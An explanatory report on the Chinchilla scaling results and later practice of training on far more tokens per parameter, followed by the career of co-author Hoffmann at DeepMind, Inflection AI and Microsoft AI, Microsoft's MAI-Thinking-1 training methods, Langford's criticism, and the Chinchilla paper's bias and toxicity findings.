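Two papers from 2026 suggest treating the exact numbers with care. *Neural Scaling Universality* refitted 235 of the Chinchilla data points and again found nearly equal scaling, with exponents of 0.51 and 0.49, but a different form of the law gave a best ratio of about 36 tokens per parameter. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues showed that fitting parabolas to fixed-budget runs gives slightly wrong answers even on perfect artificial data, because the loss curves are not exactly parabolas. They estimated the resulting waste for Meta's Llama 3 at 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. Fitting the full formula, the method that went wrong in 2022, largely avoids this problem, so it is arguably the best of the three when done properly.

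### Why developers now use far more text

Most developers in 2025 and 2026 trained their models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, took much less compute to run, but they didn't include that saving in their calculation.

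Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Running it therefore uses as much compute as training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model in a popular product can process far more than that, so making it smaller and training it for longer saves compute overall.

Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match its loss, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each token processed afterwards would take half as much. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

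Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (2024), and 554 for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had only 39. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, among models anyone can download, the amount of training text per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022. By August 2025, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

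The penalty for going this far is moderate. *On AI Scaling*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule of thumb that a model with 30 times the best ratio performs about as well as a compute-optimal model trained with a third of the compute. The corrected formula gives a similar factor, about 2.7.

Newer ways of using models also favor smaller models trained on more text. Developers often have a model attempt a problem several times, which multiplies the running cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes the number of attempts together with model size and the amount of training text, and finds that the best choice is a smaller model trained well past the Chinchilla ratio. The team trained such models and confirmed that they did better for a range of fixed running budgets. The advantage remained after further training, although these models are harder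 to fine-tune.

It is harder to tell how far a developer has departed from the rule when the model is a mixture of experts. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, was trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, or 484 counting only the active ones. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only dense models, so 20 may not be the right comparison for either figure. An estimate in the LessWrong discussion puts the optimum at about 220 tokens per parameter for a version of Llama 3.1 with 97% of its parameters inactive for each token, against 37 for the dense model. If that is roughly right, much of the apparent overtraining in these models is optimal for their architecture.

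## What has Hoffmann done since DeepMind, and what are Hoffmann's public views on AI?

Hoffmann's last confirmed post, in April 2024, was head of Microsoft AI's London hub. Much less is public about Hoffmann's years at Inflection AI and Microsoft than about those at DeepMind. Hoffmann does not seem to have spoken publicly about the risks of AI.

### Inflection AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, launched Inflection AI in March 2022. In an announcement on the website of the venture-capital firm Greylock, Suleyman described a consumer company whose software would let people talk to computers in ordinary language. The third founder and chief scientist, Karen Simonyan, had led DeepMind's deep-learning scaling team and worked with Hoffmann on *AlgebraNets* and the Chinchilla paper. Within weeks the start-up had hired more researchers from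 Google and Meta, according to a CNBC analysis carried by NBC Miami.

News reports, including those from BTW Media and OODA Loop, date Hoffmann's move only to the year 2022. The version of the Chinchilla paper released on 29 March 2022 gives a DeepMind email address for Hoffmann, and DeepMind published a blog post by Hoffmann and colleagues on 12 April. The conference version, from late that year, gives no address for Hoffmann. The move therefore probably came between mid-April and the end of 2022, though companies sometimes publish work after an author has left. Hoffmann has given no known reason for the move. Simonyan's role at Inflection may have influenced it, but that is a guess.

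Inflection's main product was Pi, a chatbot meant more for friendly conversation than for work. Suleyman told Fortune in 2024 that lessons about user trust from DeepMind had heavily influenced Pi's design. The company trained its own language models for Pi, up to Inflection-2.5 in March 2024. Wikipedia's article *Inflection AI* cites reports that the company raised $225 million in May 2022 and $1.3 billion in June 2023. News reports describe Hoffmann only as an AI scientist and engineer there, which is too vague to link Hoffmann to any particular part of Pi.

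### A late paper from DeepMind

A paper with Hoffmann as third of seven authors came out in August 2023, while Hoffmann was at Inflection. According to a footnote, Hoffmann did the work while at DeepMind, so the paper doesn't show what Hoffmann was doing at Inflection.

*Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (Mishra, Anand and colleagues, 2023) is about reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Mishra, Anand and colleagues wanted agents to reuse policies that other agents had already learned. They compared this to a tiger cub, which does not have to relearn how to walk before learning to hunt.

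They call the existing policies teachers. The agent still tries to earn as much reward as it can, but for each teacher $i$ it also tries to keep this quantity small:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(a|o)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher},i}(a|o)\right)$$

Here $\pi(a|o)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after observing $o$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the teacher's. A separate number for each teacher sets how closely the agent must follow that teacher. The researchers can choose that number by hand, or the agent can learn when to follow which teacher.

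A toy example in the paper shows why it is hard to combine skills. Suppose one skill assigns three possible actions values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another assigns them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the middle action is best for both purposes together, although neither skill rates it highest. A method that only chooses between the skills' highest-rated actions will miss it. Averaging the values finds it, but only if the two skills use similar scales. If the second skill's rewards are ten times larger, the averages become 0.3, 2.2 and 3.0, and the third action comes out best simply because the second skill rates it highest. Mishra and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by comparing the agent with its teachers' policies, not their values. They also keep the reward for the new task as a separate goal, so the agent can learn behaviour that none of its teachers have learned.

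In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the ground with help from a teacher that could already do it. The team removed the partial credit that agents normally get for being nearly upright, a change that usually makes learning much slower. Agents with the teacher learned about as fast as agents that still had the partial credit, because the teacher's guidance made up for its absence. For walking, the same teacher helped only with getting up, and the agent had to learn the rest.

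Mishra and colleagues found that following a teacher too closely can hold an agent back. On the walking task, agents that learned how much to follow each teacher did better than agents without teachers, and about as well as agents with hand-chosen settings. The results are narrower than the tiger comparison suggests, because each teacher had the same simulated body and observations as its pupil. The experiments therefore do not show that a skill can pass from one kind of robot to another.

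### Microsoft's London hub

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new consumer AI division, which included its Copilot assistant. Hoffmann also moved to Microsoft from Inflection. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said several of Inflection's staff were coming, while Bloomberg, as cited by OODA Loop, reported that most of them were.

On 7 April 2024 Microsoft announced that Hoffmann would lead a new AI hub in London. Microsoft said the hub would advance language models and their supporting infrastructure, and build tools for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers base their products. It would work with other Microsoft teams and with partners, including OpenAI. Hoffmann would start with a group already at the company's Paddington office and hire more people. Suleyman wrote the announcement, so its praise for Britain's "safety-first commitment"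 doesn't show what Hoffmann thinks.

When the hub began, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model (Fortune, 2025). Such a cap gives practical importance to the Chinchilla question of how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and text. Hoffmann was an obvious person to ask, although there is no public evidence that the hub worked on this question.

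The restriction ended with a new agreement in 2025. That November, Suleyman set up a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", and Simonyan and other senior researchers began working towards the same goal, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Ali Farhadi was leading the team by August 2026, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). After these leadership changes, an announcement from 2024 is poor evidence of who runs the London hub now. Hoffmann's post was last confirmed in April 2024, and it is unclear whether Hoffmann still holds it or still works for Microsoft.

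### How Microsoft AI trains its models

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes in detail how Microsoft AI, Hoffmann's last known employer, builds language models. It credits the work to "The Microsoft AI Team", so it does not show whether or how Hoffmann contributed.

MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Its routed layers have 512 experts and use eight at a time. Practice has moved well away from the advice in the 2022 study of mixtures of experts that Hoffmann co-wrote, which recommended 64 or 128 experts with one active. Microsoft AI says the finished model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests.

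The report cites the Chinchilla paper when it explains how much text to use. Most tests of a new design use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which Microsoft AI describes as near the Chinchilla optimum. Main training runs use 500 to 1,000, to get a smaller model that costs less to run. The figures for MAI-Thinking-1 fit that range:

$$\frac{30 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{35 \times 10^{9}\ \text{active parameters}} \approx 857$$

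A later phase of training adds 3.55 trillion tokens, which brings the ratio to about 959. If all one trillion parameters are counted instead, the main phase has only 30 tokens per parameter, not far above the Chinchilla figure of 20.

Microsoft AI's optimum of 100 to 200 is well above the 20, probably because more than 96% of this model's parameters are inactive for any one token. The top of that range is close to the LessWrong estimate for a similarly sparse model. The main run used roughly four to nine times the optimal amount of text by Microsoft AI's range, compared with forty times if the optimum is 20.

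Microsoft AI tests a proposed change on a "ladder" of models, from 365 million active parameters up to about 36 billion. Every model in a given comparison gets the same number of tokens per active parameter. The team tests at several sizes because many improvements shrink or vanish as compute grows. It first fits a scaling law to the existing design,

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ are fitted constants. Suppose a new design reaches loss $L_{\text{new}}$ with compute $C_{\text{new}}$. Solving the law for $C$ gives the compute that the old design would need to reach the same loss, and dividing by $C_{\text{new}}$ gives what the team calls the efficiency gain:

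$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{C_{\text{new}}}\left(\frac{A}{L_{\text{new}}-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A gain above 1 means the new design is more efficient. A change that passes becomes part of the design that the next change has to beat.

One comparison shows why the team also measures training time. MAI-Thinking-1 alternates layers of experts with ordinary dense layers. A version with experts in every layer, one of them shared by all tokens, had a gain of 1.03 when the team counted arithmetic operations but only 0.82 when it counted hours. It was slightly more efficient per operation, but so much slower that the alternating design was the better choice. The Chinchilla paper compared models by operations alone, a method that would have favoured the slower version.

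### Langford's criticism

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped found the AI Frontiers group at Microsoft Research, gives a much less flattering account of Microsoft AI. Microsoft moved the group of about 50 people into Microsoft AI in September 2026, and Langford left soon after. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) blames the division's leaders from Inflection and describes their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". The post names none of them, and nothing public shows that Langford had Hoffmann in mind.

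Langford accepts that bigger models predict better and that returns to scale are easier to forecast than returns to research, but complains that the leaders gave up on new ideas altogether. Langford's main example is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design that some of the group had been developing. Experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, suggest that a variant might match an ordinary model twice its size. If that held for large models, it could save a lot of money in both training and use.

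Microsoft AI's report only partly supports Langford. The team ran careful experiments on its model's design, which is hard to reconcile with "aggressively not research". But many of the components the report describes came from elsewhere, such as the arrangement of attention layers from Google's Gemma 3 and the compressed expert layers from NVIDIA. The team seems to have been good at choosing among known ideas, while Langford's group wanted to develop new ones. Langford also writes that work in a scaling-only organisation shifts towards collecting and refining data, and the report does emphasise data heavily. Microsoft AI processed all its sources itself and used no text written by language models in the main phase of training.

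The ladder was built to test whether a promising idea still works at larger scale, so it would be a good way to settle the argument about the Full Bandwidth Transformer. Langford says innovations did not get serious consideration at Microsoft AI, but this is one side of a dispute, and he spent about two months there. Microsoft Research said AI Frontiers would continue its work under the new structure, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Langford writes that the group's other founding leaders also seem to have decided to leave, which makes that assurance harder to believe.

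### Public views on AI

Hoffmann has no known interviews, talks or personal posts about AI risk, when powerful AI might arrive or how governments should regulate it. Hoffmann's known talks are about insect embryos, and the DeepMind blog post is about training language models. It is unclear whether Hoffmann has signed any open letters on AI. Suleyman, for whom Hoffmann has worked at two companies, often speaks about safety and superintelligence, but Hoffmann may not share those views.

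The closest thing to a public position from Hoffmann is the discussion of bias, toxic text and training data in the Gopher and Chinchilla papers. These are joint statements by 80 and 22 authors respectively, and neither paper attributes any of them to Hoffmann individually.

Hoffmann and colleagues warn that language models can produce offensive text, repeat social prejudices and leak private information. They expected Chinchilla to have much the same problems as Gopher, since the two had similar designs and training data. To look for gender bias, they used Winogender, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in a sentence that mentions someone's occupation. The right answer fits the stereotype about who does the job in some sentences and goes against it in others.

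| Correct answers on Winogender | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Male pronoun, fits the stereotype | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Male pronoun, against the stereotype | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Female pronoun, fits the stereotype | 75.8% | 82.5% |
| Female pronoun, against the stereotype | 66.7% | 76.7% |

Chinchilla did better in every row, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is less biased. A better measure of stereotyping is the gap in scores between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. This gap fell from 9.1 points to 5.8 for female pronouns but was 17.5 points in both models for male pronouns. The paper describes the improvement as uneven.

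To test for toxicity, the team had Chinchilla write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a difference the team called negligible. Rae and colleagues had similarly found that larger models were hardly more toxic when they wrote unprompted. The Chinchilla paper nevertheless concludes that Chinchilla "seems less affected than Gopher" by bias and toxicity. Its results support that for some bias measures but not for toxicity, where Chinchilla scored slightly higher. The team also stressed that its tests were far from comprehensive.

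Hoffmann and colleagues noted that developers who follow the paper's advice and train on trillions of tokens will have to take most of the text from the web, which contains abuse, prejudice and personal details. Even if the share of such material stays the same, the amount grows with the dataset. The researchers therefore called on developers to collect data responsibly and examine what is in it. They also expected larger datasets to help only if the text was of high quality, though they described this as speculation.
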